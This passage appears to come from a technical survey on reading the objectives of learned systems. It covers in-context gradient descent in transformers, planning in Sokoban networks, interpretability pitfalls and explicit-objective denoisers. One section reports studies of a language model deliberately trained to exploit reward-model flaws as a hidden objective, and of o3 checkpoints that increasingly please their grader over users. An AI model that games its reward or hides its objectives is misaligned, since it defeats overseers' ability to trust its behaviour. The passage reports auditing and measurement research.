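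The penalty on each move can also change which action looks best. Ignoring the discount, a reward of 1.2 after ten moves is worth more than a reward of 1 after two. With the penalty, the two are worth 0.7 and 0.9, so an agent trained with DQNReg would prefer the quicker one. This is a mistake in an environment where only the final reward matters, but a user who has read the formula can predict it, or replace 0.1 with a smaller number. Someone who uses DiscoRL would have to discover a similar preference by experiment. However, restricting a search to short formulas limits what it can find, one of the trade-offs that Goldie and colleagues examined when they compared methods of learning such algorithms.

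In LPG, DiscoRL and the evolutionary search, the reward remains explicit in the outer loop, which uses it to evaluate every candidate rule. Each environment supplies the reward as a number that people can record, so users can check the results without understanding the rule, as they can with a learned optimizer on a given loss.

But the outer loop can only test a rule in the environments it includes. When Co-Reyes and colleagues ran their search on a single task, balancing a pole on a cart, it reached the maximum score with a version of DQN's formula that lacked the discount factor γ. A reader can see at once that this loss weights distant rewards as much as immediate ones. The pole task's scores did not reveal the omission, and the search found the complete formula only after the researchers added a second task, landing a spacecraft.

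## Whether an objective can be read out of a trained network

Anyone can read DQNReg, because the search that found it produced a formula. If training has produced an optimizer inside a network, there is no formula, so researchers have to look for the objective in the network's weights and activations. They have made the most progress with small transformers that learn a rule from examples in their input and small recurrent networks that plan moves in the puzzle game Sokoban. For large language models, they have relied more on studying behavior.

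### A gradient step inside an attention layer

A short calculation shows how one layer of a simplified transformer can carry out the gradient-descent step that von Oswald and colleagues described in 2022. Suppose the input contains N examples, each a number xᵢ with its answer yᵢ, followed by a new number x for which the model must predict the answer. If the prediction has the form wx, the squared error on the examples is

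L(w) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)².

One step of gradient descent with step size α changes w by

Δw = (α/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − wxᵢ)xᵢ,

so it changes the prediction for x by

Δw · x = (α/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − wxᵢ)(xᵢx).

An attention layer can compute this sum. It computes a key and a value for each example, and a query for the new input. It multiplies each key by the query to get a score, then adds up the values, each weighted by its score. Standard attention first applies a softmax function to the scores, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1. Linear attention, a simplified version, skips this step. If the key is xᵢ, the query is x and the value is yᵢ − wxᵢ, the weighted sum matches the one in the formula, and a final matrix supplies the factor α/N.

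With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new input of 3, w = 0 and α = 0.4, gradient descent raises w to 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2 and predicts 6. The attention layer computes the scores 3 and 6, weights the values 2 and 4 by them, and gets the same prediction, 0.2 × (6 + 24) = 6. The layer only changes the prediction and never stores the new w.

The squared error appears in this layer only through the values, because its slope is proportional to the difference between prediction and answer. For absolute error, each value would have to be the sign of that difference, which a linear calculation can't produce.

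To test whether training would produce this construction, von Oswald and colleagues trained a linear attention layer on a stream of new regression problems, typically with ten examples each. They compared it with a hand-built layer in which they tuned only the step size. On 10,000 new problems, the two layers made almost identical predictions, and averaging their weights, after a correction for scale, did not raise the loss. When the inputs were larger than in training, the step size was too large for both layers, and their losses rose together. This shared failure is good evidence that the layers used the same procedure, since different procedures that agree on familiar problems could easily disagree on unfamiliar ones.

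*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) gives a mathematical reason for the match. It proves that when a single linear attention layer reaches the lowest possible loss on linear regression data, it implements one step of gradient descent. The layer is too limited to do better than that. This explains why training produced gradient descent here, but it gives little reason to expect the same from a network that can perform a wider range of computations.

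Deeper networks are harder to match to gradient descent. Transformers with several linear attention layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues reproduced the transformers' predictions with a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step to even out the curvature. For five layers, this required tuning ten numbers. But averaging the trained and constructed weights now raised the loss, so the evidence for a match came from what the network computed rather than from its weights.

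### An objective that predicts a mistake

Companies train language models to predict what comes next in a text, not to solve regression problems. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues therefore trained transformers to continue sequences. In the simplest task, each state in a sequence was the previous state multiplied by a matrix, plus noise. Every sequence had a new random matrix, so a model could not do well by memorizing one.

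The base objective was the squared error of the predictions, averaged over all sequences. The researchers suspected that the trained models were minimizing a different function, which depends on a single sequence:

L_t(Φ) = Σₖ ½‖sₖ₊₁ − Φsₖ‖²,

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the states, the sum covers the steps up to time t, and Φ is the model's current estimate of the matrix. This function is their proposed mesa-objective. For the sequence of single numbers 8, 4, 2, it is lowest at Φ = 0.5, which predicts 1 as the next number.

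To take a gradient step on this function, a model needs each state together with the one before it, but it receives them one at a time. The researchers trained probes, simple linear models that recover one piece of information from a network's internal activity, to test whether the model had combined the two states. After the first layer of a seven-layer transformer, a probe could recover the previous state almost perfectly from the activity at the current position. When the models saw only part of each state, probes could recover several earlier observations, which the models need to predict well in that case.

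The clearest result came from a network with a single linear attention layer. Its weights visibly matched the construction for one gradient step, with a learned step size and a learned starting estimate for Φ. For deeper linear networks, the researchers found a formula that describes each attention head (one of several attention calculations that run in parallel in a layer) with 16 numbers instead of the original 3,200. The formula described the trained network almost perfectly, but they found it hard to interpret as optimization.

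They therefore went back to probes and found that both the next state and a version of the input corrected for uneven curvature became easier to decode from layer to layer. Any network that gradually improves its prediction could produce the first result. The second is better evidence for their account, because their proposed algorithm computes the corrected input as a specific intermediate result. In standard transformers with three and seven layers, the prediction error also fell with sequence length almost exactly as it did for three and seven steps of that algorithm, even though they had tuned the algorithm's settings for accuracy and not to imitate the transformers.

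The mesa-objective also explains a mistake the trained models made when the researchers gave them ordinary regression problems, written as a sequence of inputs and answers. For example, if the rule is "double the number", the examples are (1, 2) and (3, 6), and the new input is 5, the model receives 1, 2, 3, 6, 5. The mesa-objective includes the error in predicting each number from the one before, so it counts the false pairs (2, 3) and (6, 5) as well as the true ones. It is lowest at Φ = 1.12, which gives an answer of 5.6 instead of 10.

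The trained models did worse on such problems than they could have, and their error rose before it fell as more examples arrived. A linear model fitted to the same consecutive pairs showed a similar pattern. When the researchers trained a separator to put between the examples, the errors shrank considerably. The objective inferred from one kind of task had correctly predicted how the models would fail on another. This is a much stronger test of the objective than checking that it fits the behavior it was inferred from.

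Even here, the network contains steps that lower L_t but no part that computes its value. Researchers can write the function down and evaluate it themselves, but they can't replace it with another inside the network. Von Oswald and colleagues also already knew what to look for, because they had generated the sequences and knew the best way to predict them. They acknowledge that their sequences lack the layered structure of language and that the phenomenon needs more study outside this controlled setting.

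### The dispute over language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argued that such results provide little evidence about real language models. Even if some weights make a transformer perform gradient descent, training on ordinary text may not produce them. In most of the earlier experiments, transformers were trained directly on the kind of problem they were later tested on.

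Shen and colleagues also compared the hand-built construction with LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. At that size, the construction needs key and query matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, and LLaMA's matrices have far fewer zeros. A network could perform the same calculation in rotated coordinates, where the matrices would contain few zeros, which weakens this objection. Their objection about the number of examples in a prompt is harder to answer. The construction divides by that number, and nobody had explained how a fixed set of weights would adjust when it changes.

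Shen and colleagues mainly argue that the order of examples affects in-context learning but not batch gradient descent, which averages over the examples. When they put eight examples into LLaMA's prompt in ten different orders, the predictions changed considerably. The changes were larger than after training with Adam or with gradient descent on one example at a time, both of which can depend on order. This result rules out an exact match with batch gradient descent, but not every related procedure. In a language model, each position receives information only from earlier ones, and von Oswald and colleagues had noted that stacking their gradient layers under this restriction gives an unusual, biased algorithm. That algorithm would also depend on order.

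On four text-classification tasks, Shen and colleagues compared putting examples in a model's prompt with training the model on the same examples by gradient descent. The model ranked likely next words differently under the two methods, and the difference was larger than the one caused by reordering the prompt. Eight examples were also too few for gradient descent to work well. When sorting news articles by topic, the trained model was 42% accurate with eight examples and 69% accurate with 512.

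This comparison tests a stronger claim than the one von Oswald and colleagues made. They proposed that the transformer performs gradient descent on a small model hidden within its activity, not on its own weights. Shen and colleagues tried to allow for this by training only one matrix in a single layer, but they could not search every place a hidden model might be. They concluded that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis."

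Whether an objective can be read out of a trained network was still an open question in late 2025. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposed that transformers may learn to classify from examples by a form of gradient descent that works through similarities between inputs. The same month, Mittal and colleagues accepted that researchers had recovered gradient descent from such models under certain assumptions, but said it was unclear how those findings generalize beyond specific setups. So far, then, the networks that can be read this way are small ones working on problems with a known best solution.

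### Plans in a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a different kind of test because its training reward has several parts, and a network could learn some but not others. In the usual version, the player earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every move.

The researchers studied recurrent networks with three layers, which run three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers that corresponds to the board. Nobody programmed a search procedure or the rules of the game into these networks.

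Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, guessed that a network that plans would represent, for every square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Their probes decoded both directions from the network's activity at that square, far more accurately than probes that received only the board. The decoded plans grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and they changed when a route turned out to be blocked.

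To test whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. They changed the activity on the short route to indicate that the player or box would never go there, and added a signal for the first move of the long route. Depending on the layer, the player then took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases and pushed a box along it in 56% to 81%. With random changes of similar size, the average rates were between 4% and 34%.

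These interventions changed how the network reached its goal but did not change the goal. Bush and colleagues counted an intervention as successful only if the player still solved the level by getting every box onto a target.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports similar tests on difficult standard levels. The researchers' probe predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. Changing the network's activity redirected a box in 49% of cases on average, and in 82.5% when they counted a case as a success if the box could be redirected in any of the other three directions. Many failures involved pushes that would have trapped the box. If the researchers stopped intervening after forcing a bad plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

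This recovery suggests that something more lasting than the current plan guides the network. But Taufeeque and colleagues could not find the value of each plan with a trained probe. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest value.

The 2024 study also shows how behavior can mislead someone who tries to infer an objective from it. Early in a level, the player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every move carries a 0.1-point penalty. The circles mostly serve to give the network more time to compute, but an observer might conclude that it had never learned to avoid wasted moves. The plan decoded from the network was less accurate than usual when a circle began, and it improved about 60% faster during the circle than at other times. When the researchers made the network wait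 for six steps at the start of a level, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared.

### What the network prefers

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that they could read the network's plan without probes. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 store parts of a path. A high number at a square in a "right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will move right. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels carried over from one step to the next, the share of levels solved fell by 58%. Doing the same to the other 37 lowered it by only 10.5%.

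| What researchers changed | Study | How often behavior followed |
|---|---|---|
| The player's planned route | Bush and colleagues | 90–99% |
| A box's planned route | Bush and colleagues | 56–81% |
| A box's direction, located with a probe | Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 | 49% on average, 82.5% at best |
| A box's direction, in the path channels | Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025 | 86% |
| The player's next move, in channels for that purpose | Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025 | 99% or more |

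The rates aren't strictly comparable, because Bush and colleagues required the player to complete a whole level by the long route, while the other studies checked individual moves.

The weights show how the network builds its plan. Some of them extend a path one square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target. Walls produce negative numbers, which travel back along the path and erase it, so another path can replace it. When two directions are active for the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one remains.

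The numbers in the path channels therefore record the plan, and their size determines which alternative the network chooses. Taufeeque and colleagues compare them to a learned estimate of each action's value. They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer that acts in an environment, and that this settles whether such systems exist.

They also found that this internal value differs from the training reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 points for each move, so a value that matched it would be lower for a longer path. The numbers in the path channels show no such penalty. To confirm this, the researchers built a level with one route of 13 moves and another of 7. They started the network with both routes already drawn except for the last two squares of each, and the network chose the longer route. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one was missing two, the network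 chose the shorter route.

The network therefore takes the route that first connects with a strong signal. On ordinary levels this is usually the shorter route, because paths grow at a limited speed, so the network behaves as if extra moves carried a penalty. This preference comes from how the search works, and no penalty is stored in the values for an inspector to find. Someone who watched only ordinary games would infer a penalty that fails to predict what the network does in the specially prepared level.

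The training method requires the network to output an estimate of future reward. Taufeeque and colleagues think the network probably computes it by counting the squares in the finished plan. This output is the part of the network that most resembles the training objective, but the network computes it after planning and doesn't use it to choose the route.

Whether this counts as finding an objective depends on how "objective" is defined. The researchers found plans, a way to predict where moves lead, and a standard for choosing between partial routes. They did not find a separate function for "boxes on targets" that someone could swap for another goal. Several channels mark where the targets are, but changing those channels would at most move the targets, as loading a new level does.

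The account also doesn't explain how the network switches between boxes, or why small, apparently irrelevant changes to a level sometimes alter the plan. But the main mechanisms it describes do seem to be reliable results of training, since four more networks of the same design, trained from different random starts, developed the same kinds of channels and connections.

### When the method adds to the effect

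When changing part of a network strongly changes its output, researchers often take this as evidence that they have found the right part. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) showed that this can be a mistake when a training procedure chooses which part to change.

In the standard experiment, researchers run a language model on two inputs, such as a positive and a negative film review. They copy some of the model's internal state from one run into the other and measure how much the answer changes. In a popular method, distributed alignment search, they train a direction within the state so that copying only the component along it produces the intended answer.

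The learned part often has a larger effect than the whole state that contains it. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, copying one learned direction just before the output moved the answer on film reviews three times as far as copying the entire state. Tanyel and Ayvaz proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole has an effect of 1 and one part has an effect of 3, the rest must have an effect of −2. The method has then found a part whose effect the rest of the state normally counteracts, so the larger effect doesn't show that the method has isolated the concept more cleanly.

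The cause is mainly the training objective for the direction, which usually keeps rewarding a larger effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. This held across fourteen models at the last state before the output. With the usual training objective, the method also produced effects at places inside the network where copying the whole state had no significant effect. Someone using it to look for a model's objective could therefore find a location that convincingly seems to represent the objective but doesn't do so in normal operation.

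The Sokoban results are less vulnerable to this problem because Bush and colleagues trained their probes to predict future moves rather than to maximize the effect of an intervention, and the path channels are parts of the network that training had already set apart. However, the 2024 study searched for the intervention strength that worked best, so its success rates show how far researchers can steer the network, not how much each signal contributes without intervention.

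### Looking for objectives from outside

Nobody has a list of channels to inspect in a large language model, and auditors usually don't know what objective they are looking for. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could find an objective that the researchers had deliberately put in a model.

Researchers first trained a language model on documents that described flaws in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. One flaw the documents described was that reward models score recipes higher if they contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws. It also exploited others that this training had never rewarded, which suggests it had learned something more general than a list of tricks, roughly "do whatever reward models score highly."

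Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three identified the hidden objective. They searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behavior, and used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into many features that people can try to label. The fourth team could only send the model questions, without access to its weights or training data, and did not identify the objective.

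The experiment showed that auditors can discover an objective they were not told about. It was a favorable case, because the training documents described the flaws in plain language, so a search of the data could reveal them directly. An objective that arose by accident might not be described there. The teams also recovered a description of the objective in words, supported by several kinds of evidence, rather than a function they could evaluate on any answer or replace.

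*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., July 2026) studies an objective that nobody had planted. In most training, an answer that satisfies the user also earns reward from the grader, so good behavior doesn't reveal whether a model is trying to satisfy the user or get the reward. To tell these apart, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed.

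The method tests the model in cases where pleasing the grader conflicts with another objective it might have. Later versions of the model acted to please the grader more often. Because the researchers compared stages of the same training run, this is good evidence that reinforcement learning had moved the model toward pleasing its grader.

A model's choices between a grader and a user are limited evidence about what is inside the model. A network that predicted its reward and chose answers to maximize it would side with the grader, but so would one that had learned many separate habits of following cues about how its work will be judged. The two might respond differently to a grader unlike any in their training, or to an attempt to remove the tendency by changing one part of the network.

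## What a readable objective costs in performance

Engineers can avoid some of this investigation by building a system around a function they can evaluate from the start. Many don't, because they expect the system to perform worse. It might give less accurate answers, need more computing to train or run, or take longer to get working. A system can have one of these drawbacks without the others.

The best evidence comes from pairs of systems that do the same task and differ only in whether they have an explicit objective. Few such pairs exist, and the closest matches are in image restoration.

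### Denoisers with and without a potential

The trained denoisers that Reehorst and Schniter tested in 2018 didn't exactly follow the gradient of any function. Hurault, Leclaire and Papadakis (2021), in *Gradient Step Denoiser for convergent Plug-and-Play*, built one that does. It has the form

D(x) = x − ∇g(x),

where g gives each image x a single number. Removing noise is then one step of gradient descent on g, with a step size of 1.

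They first used an ordinary network for g, similar to one that classifies images, and it denoised poorly. They then started from a type of network N that was already good at denoising, and defined

g(x) = ½‖x − N(x)‖².

This measures how much N would change the image. The denoiser becomes

D(x) = N(x) + J(x)ᵀ(x − N(x)),

where J is the Jacobian of N. The second term corrects the output of N so that the result follows a gradient.

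An image of two pixels shows how the correction works. Let N multiply the image by the matrix

W = [[0.5, 0.2], [0, 0.5]].

The second pixel affects the first, but the first doesn't affect the second, so N has no potential. The corrected denoiser multiplies the image by

W + Wᵀ − WᵀW = [[0.75, 0.10], [0.10, 0.71]],

which is symmetric. The correction also changes how strongly the denoiser acts, but this does no harm, because training adjusts N until D removes noise well.

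For comparison, Hurault and colleagues trained a network with the same architecture and loss but without the constraint. They measured quality in decibels. An increase of 10 decibels cuts the squared error to a tenth, and an increase of 0.1 cuts it by about 2%. *Proximal Denoiser for Convergent Plug-and-Play Optimization with Nonconvex Regularization* (2022) reports the following averages for 68 photographs. The noise levels are standard deviations for pixel values from 0 to 255.

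| Denoiser | Noise 5 | Noise 10 | Noise 15 | Noise 20 | Noise 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained network | 40.19 | 36.10 | 33.85 | 32.34 | 31.21 |
| Gradient-step denoiser | 40.27 | 36.16 | 33.92 | 32.41 | 31.28 |
| Proximal denoiser (strong penalty) | 40.04 | 35.86 | 33.51 | 31.88 | 30.64 |

The gradient-step denoiser is slightly more accurate at every noise level, so using an explicit function did not reduce accuracy. A plausible reason is that the best possible denoiser is a gradient step on a function of how probable each noisy image is, so requiring a gradient step excludes only worse denoisers.

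The gradient-step denoiser was slower than the unconstrained network. On one graphics chip, it took 10.4 milliseconds for a 256 × 256 pixel image, compared with 6.3 for the unconstrained network, because computing ∇g requires a backward pass through the network. The comparison matches the two in architecture, data and loss, but not in computing time. Enlarging the unconstrained network until it took as long would probably improve it only a little. A version with twice as many residual blocks, trained on a different loss, took 69.8 milliseconds and was only about 0.05 decibels better than the gradient-step denoiser.

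### A stricter constraint

The last row of the table comes from a constraint that some restoration algorithms need. These algorithms use the denoiser as a proximal step, which takes an image z and returns the image x that minimizes

½‖x − z‖² + φ(x).

The result is a compromise between staying close to z and lowering φ. A gradient-step denoiser is also a proximal step if its corrections to any two images differ by less than the images themselves do. The ordinary gradient-step denoiser violated this condition. At the strongest noise, its corrections were measured to differ by up to 3.27 times as much as the images. The 2022 researchers therefore trained it further with a penalty on this ratio. With the strong penalty, the denoiser met the condition on all the test images, although a penalty can't guarantee this for every image.

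The stricter denoiser was 0.15 decibels worse than the unconstrained network at the weakest noise and 0.57 decibels worse at the strongest, where the gap corresponds to about 14% more squared error. This drop in performance comes from requiring the function to suit a particular kind of algorithm, not from having an explicit function, because the gradient-step denoiser already has one.

The constraint also had an advantage when the noise was far stronger than in training. *From the Gradient-Step Denoiser to the Proximal Denoiser* (Herfeld, Denis de Senneville and colleagues, 2025) reports that the proximal denoiser did better on such noise than the gradient-step denoiser, which produced visible artifacts.

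One denoiser can correspond to two different explicit functions. For example, D(z) = 0.75z is both a gradient step on z²/8 and the proximal step for x²/6. The restoration algorithm determines which function belongs in the objective, so someone who has only the denoiser can't tell what the whole system minimizes.

### Restoring images with a known objective

An algorithm can sharpen a blurred photograph by minimizing f(x) + λg(x), where f measures how well the image x accounts for the blurred one and λ sets the weight of the learned function g. The next table gives average results for ten kinds of blur on the same 68 photographs, again in decibels. DPIR is a leading method without an explicit objective.

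| Method | Explicit objective | Weak noise | Medium noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPIR | No | 31.93 | 28.30 | 26.82 |
| Gradient-step denoiser | Yes | 31.70 | 28.28 | 26.86 |
| Proximal denoiser, proximal gradient descent | Yes | 30.57 | 27.80 | 26.61 |
| Proximal denoiser, Douglas–Rachford splitting | Yes | 31.54 | 28.07 | 26.60 |

The method with the gradient-step denoiser loses 0.23 decibels at weak noise and nothing at strong noise. The two rows for the proximal denoiser differ by almost a decibel at weak noise, although both use the same trained network. The convergence proof for proximal gradient descent limits λ, but the proof for the other algorithm does not. Most of the loss with proximal gradient descent therefore comes from the limit on λ, and switching to the other algorithm recovers it.

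This comparison is less fair than the one between denoisers. DPIR uses the larger network and takes eight steps, lowering the denoiser's noise setting as it goes. The gradient-step method keeps the noise setting fixed and can take up to 400 steps. At the speeds measured for a single image, its denoising takes up to 4.2 seconds, compared with about 0.6 for DPIR.

In return, users can compute the objective at every step and check that it is falling. Hurault and colleagues used this check in a safeguard that shortens any step that doesn't lower the objective enough. The same safeguard would have monitored the wrong quantity in the 2018 starfish experiment. Hurault and colleagues also proved that the objective converges under their method, whereas DPIR can diverge if it keeps running. This may not matter to a user who always stops after eight steps, but DPIR users have no way to know what the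 finished image minimizes.

Lowering the noise setting during a run is one of the main techniques behind methods like DPIR, but until recently most convergence theory didn't cover it. *Convergent Plug-and-Play Image Restoration with Annealed Noise Levels* (Hurault, 2026) extended the theory to runs in which the noise setting, σ, falls toward a small final value ε. The objective, f + λg_σ, then changes slightly at each step. Hurault proved that the slope of the final objective, f + λg_ε, shrinks to zero along the run, regardless of how fast σ falls.

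Herfeld and colleagues wrote that the earlier methods couldn't fill large holes in an image. Hurault used a newer gradient-step denoiser to fill a 64 × 64 pixel hole in a picture of a face. A small fixed noise setting left a flat patch, and a large fixed one produced a face that lacked detail, but the same denoiser produced a sharp face when the setting decreased. Hurault also found that decreasing settings consistently beat fixed ones on several restoration tasks, so an explicit objective no longer requires a fixed noise setting.

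The face also shows how little an objective may settle by itself. A run that keeps the setting at ε and a run that lowers it to ε have the same final objective, yet one can end at a flat patch and the other at a sharp face. Both may be places where the slope is zero. For the version with a proximal denoiser, the objective even contains the step size γ:

f + φ_ε/γ.

Halving the step size doubles the weight of the prior, so a setting that appears to affect only how the algorithm runs also changes the objective it minimizes.

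### How much of the function people can read

An explicit function can still be hard to understand. *Learning Regularization Functionals for Inverse Problems* (Hertrich, Wong and colleagues, 2025) collects learned regularizers from many research groups in one software framework, because separate implementations had made them hard to compare. The ten designs range from about 15,000 to about four million parameters.

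The smallest ones apply a set of learned filters to the image and pass the results through a simple curve:

R(x) = Σⱼ ψⱼ(Wⱼx),

where Wⱼ is a filter, ψⱼ is its curve, and the sum also runs over all positions in the image. If the filters take the differences between neighboring pixels and the curve is the absolute value, R is total variation, a classical hand-written regularizer. In one trained example, all 64 filters fit in a single picture, and their curves are scaled copies of one shared curve. People can read such a function in roughly the way they read a formula. The designs with four million parameters contain large networks, so people can evaluate them but not read them.

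Some designs also force R to be convex, or bowl-shaped. If the measurement term is also convex, an optimizer can't get stuck in a false minimum, so the objective alone determines how good the final answer is. Hertrich and colleagues note that convexity also limits what R can express. They tried adding layers to make one convex design more flexible, but the layers were hard to train and brought no significant improvement.

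Training such functions also takes design effort. Engineers can adjust R until the restored images are good, but this means solving a restoration problem repeatedly during training. If they do this by unrolling, memory use grows with the number of steps. They can instead train R to tell good images from bad ones without restoring anything, but then they have to find a suitable weight for R on every new task. An unconstrained denoiser avoids both problems because engineers can train it directly on pairs of noisy and clean images.

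### Learning an energy or only its gradient

Designers of image generators face the same choice as designers of denoisers. A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, starts from noise and repeatedly moves toward more probable images. This requires only a direction at each point, called the score. Designers can train an unconstrained network to output the score, or they can train a network to output an energy and compute the score as minus the energy's gradient. An energy also lets people compare how probable two images are under the model.

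Hurault and colleagues found that denoisers perform poorly when the network outputs the objective's value directly, and they report that Salimans and Ho noticed the same problem in 2021. The remedy was to compute the value as ½‖x − N(x)‖², where N is the network. This let designers keep the architecture that already worked. An explicit objective can appear to reduce accuracy a lot when the architecture is wrong, but it did not reduce accuracy in the denoising tests once a suitable one was found. Many reports that readable systems perform worse may arise because designers have not yet found a suitable architecture.

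Language models provide weaker evidence so far. Gladstone and colleagues wrote in 2025 that energy-based models had long been hard to scale up and that there was no publicly known foundation model (a large general-purpose model) of this type. They developed Energy-Based Transformers to try to change this. One version predicts all the positions in a text in parallel, as GPT models do in training, and another processes a whole sequence in both directions. They also added training techniques that make the energy smoother and closer to convex. Smoother energies should be easier to descend, and these techniques may also help an energy keep its meaning when the number of steps changes.

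An ordinary transformer makes a prediction with one forward pass, while a model that descends an energy needs a forward and a backward pass for every step. If the two passes together take 1.65 times as much computation as a forward pass alone, as they did for the gradient-step denoiser, three steps take about five times as much as one ordinary prediction. Training also takes more computation, because it has to backpropagate through the descent steps. A fair test would give an ordinary transformer the same amount of computation, for instance by making it larger or letting it reason longer before it answers.

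### Solving a stated problem in every layer

In sequence models, following an objective more faithfully can improve accuracy. Several recent language-model designs replace standard attention with layers that keep a fixed-size memory. Each layer can be understood as fitting a small regression model to the text so far, usually with one approximate update per word that takes little compute. MesaNet, a 2025 design by von Oswald and colleagues, states the regression problem explicitly and has the layer solve it at every position.

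Suppose that the examples are (2, 4) and (4, 8), both of which fit the rule "double the number". Starting from w = 0 with a step size of 0.2, one gradient step on the average squared error gives

w = 0.2 × (2 × 4 + 4 × 8) = 8,

which is far too large. Solving the least-squares problem gives

w = 40/20 = 2.

If the inputs had been half as large, the same gradient step would have given exactly 2. An approximate update works well only for inputs of the size it was tuned for, while the exact solution adjusts to the inputs.

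In a real layer the inputs are long lists of numbers, so the division becomes a system of linear equations. MesaNet solves it with the conjugate gradient method, a classical procedure that improves the answer over several rounds. It predicted text better than earlier designs that used approximate updates, but it needed more computing to run. Here the explicit objective improves accuracy but requires more computing, whereas interpretability is usually said to reduce accuracy.

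Giving a layer an explicit regression objective makes only part of the model readable. The regression problem relates numbers that the trained network computes from the text, so someone can know exactly what the layer minimizes without knowing what those numbers represent or what the model as a whole does with the result.

### Readable rules for reinforcement learning

Goldie and colleagues compared several ways of finding a learning rule for reinforcement learning. The outer objective was always the reward that agents collected, so the comparison is about how readable the rule is, not whether there is an explicit goal. They trained rules as neural networks, copied some of these into other networks or into formulas, and asked a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to write rules as code. The language model could use the scores of its earlier attempts.

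They trained most of the rules on either a simulated four-legged robot called Ant or a set of small video games, then tested them on the training tasks and new ones. The overall ratings were as follows.

| Source of the rule | Experience needed in the environments | Time to find the rule | Speed of the finished rule | Interpretability | Scaling to complex rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained directly | High | Slow | Slow | Bad | Best |
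| Copy in a network of the same size | None extra | Slow | Slow | Bad | Good |
| Copy in a smaller network | None extra | Medium | Medium | Bad | Good |
| Formula fitted to a network | None extra | Medium to slow | Fast | Medium | Bad |
| Code from a language model | Low | Fast | Fast | Good | Medium |

No method was best in every case. The language model's code for a rule that limits how far each update changes an agent's behavior did worst on the training tasks but best on new ones. Its code for an optimizer with only eight simple inputs was clearly best on both. The language model failed on OPEN, which has many more inputs, and many of the programs it proposed didn't run. When the researchers started it from Adam instead, it produced an optimizer that did better on new tasks than the trained network, but that optimizer was barely different from Adam.

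Part of the language model's advantage came from tuning. Its optimizers used a learning rate that people had tuned separately for every environment, including the test environments, while the trained networks had no such tuning. Goldie and colleagues also ran each training procedure only once, because of the cost. The results are useful for choosing a method, but they don't cleanly measure how much performance is lost by making the objective readable.

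Formulas were the least successful. Goldie and colleagues didn't try to fit one to a recurrent rule, because it would have needed hundreds of variables and the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length. They did obtain formulas for networks without memory, and these are readable enough to show what went wrong.

One of them came from the optimizer with eight inputs, after training on the video games. With rounded constants, it simplifies to

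step = max(0, tanh(0.0015 + 0.00037(M + 0.54g))),

where g is the gradient and M is the sum of four running averages of past gradients. When all the gradients are zero, this rule still moves every weight by 0.0015. It can stop a weight but never move it in the opposite direction. Gradient descent reverses direction whenever the slope changes sign, so this formula lacks the most basic property of an optimizer.

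One formula for OPEN, trained on Ant, leaves out the current gradient. It uses only the size of one running average and a random number, and it moves every weight by about −0.0004 plus some noise. Such results may arise because the search scored formulas by how closely they matched the network's outputs, which are tiny. If a network's steps are 0.001 and −0.001 equally often, a formula that always gives zero has a mean squared error of only one-millionth, even though it would never change the weights.

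These failures reduce accuracy, but they come from the search for a formula. The results don't imply that no good short formula exists. Goldie and colleagues recommend asking a language model for a rule rather than fitting a formula to a network, if there is a good hand-written rule to start from. They couldn't use the language model for Learned Policy Gradient either, because its predictions have no assigned meaning and so there was no such rule.

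Code is easier to check than a network, but someone still has to check it. PPO, a standard hand-written method, limits how much one update can change the probability of an action, whether the action turned out better or worse than expected. The best replacement that the language model wrote for the video games multiplies the action's advantage (how much better than expected it turned out) by a factor that is never negative, then replaces negative results with zero. This removes the limit for every action that turned out worse than expected. The comment in the code covers only the requirement that the result not be negative. A careful reader can find the missing limit in a few lines of code, whereas finding it in a network would take experiments.

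### Learned optimizers against hand-written ones

The user supplies the loss for both VeLO, a learned optimizer, and Adam, a hand-designed one. Comparing them therefore measures how much performance users give up by choosing an update rule they can read over a learned one.

VeLO, the largest attempt to show that a learned rule is worth having, used 4,000 months of TPU time. The 2023 re-evaluation tested it on a standard set of training tasks. VeLO was not reliably better than hand-written optimizers, nor faster at lowering the training loss, so users could have kept a hand-written rule of a few lines without losing performance on those tasks.

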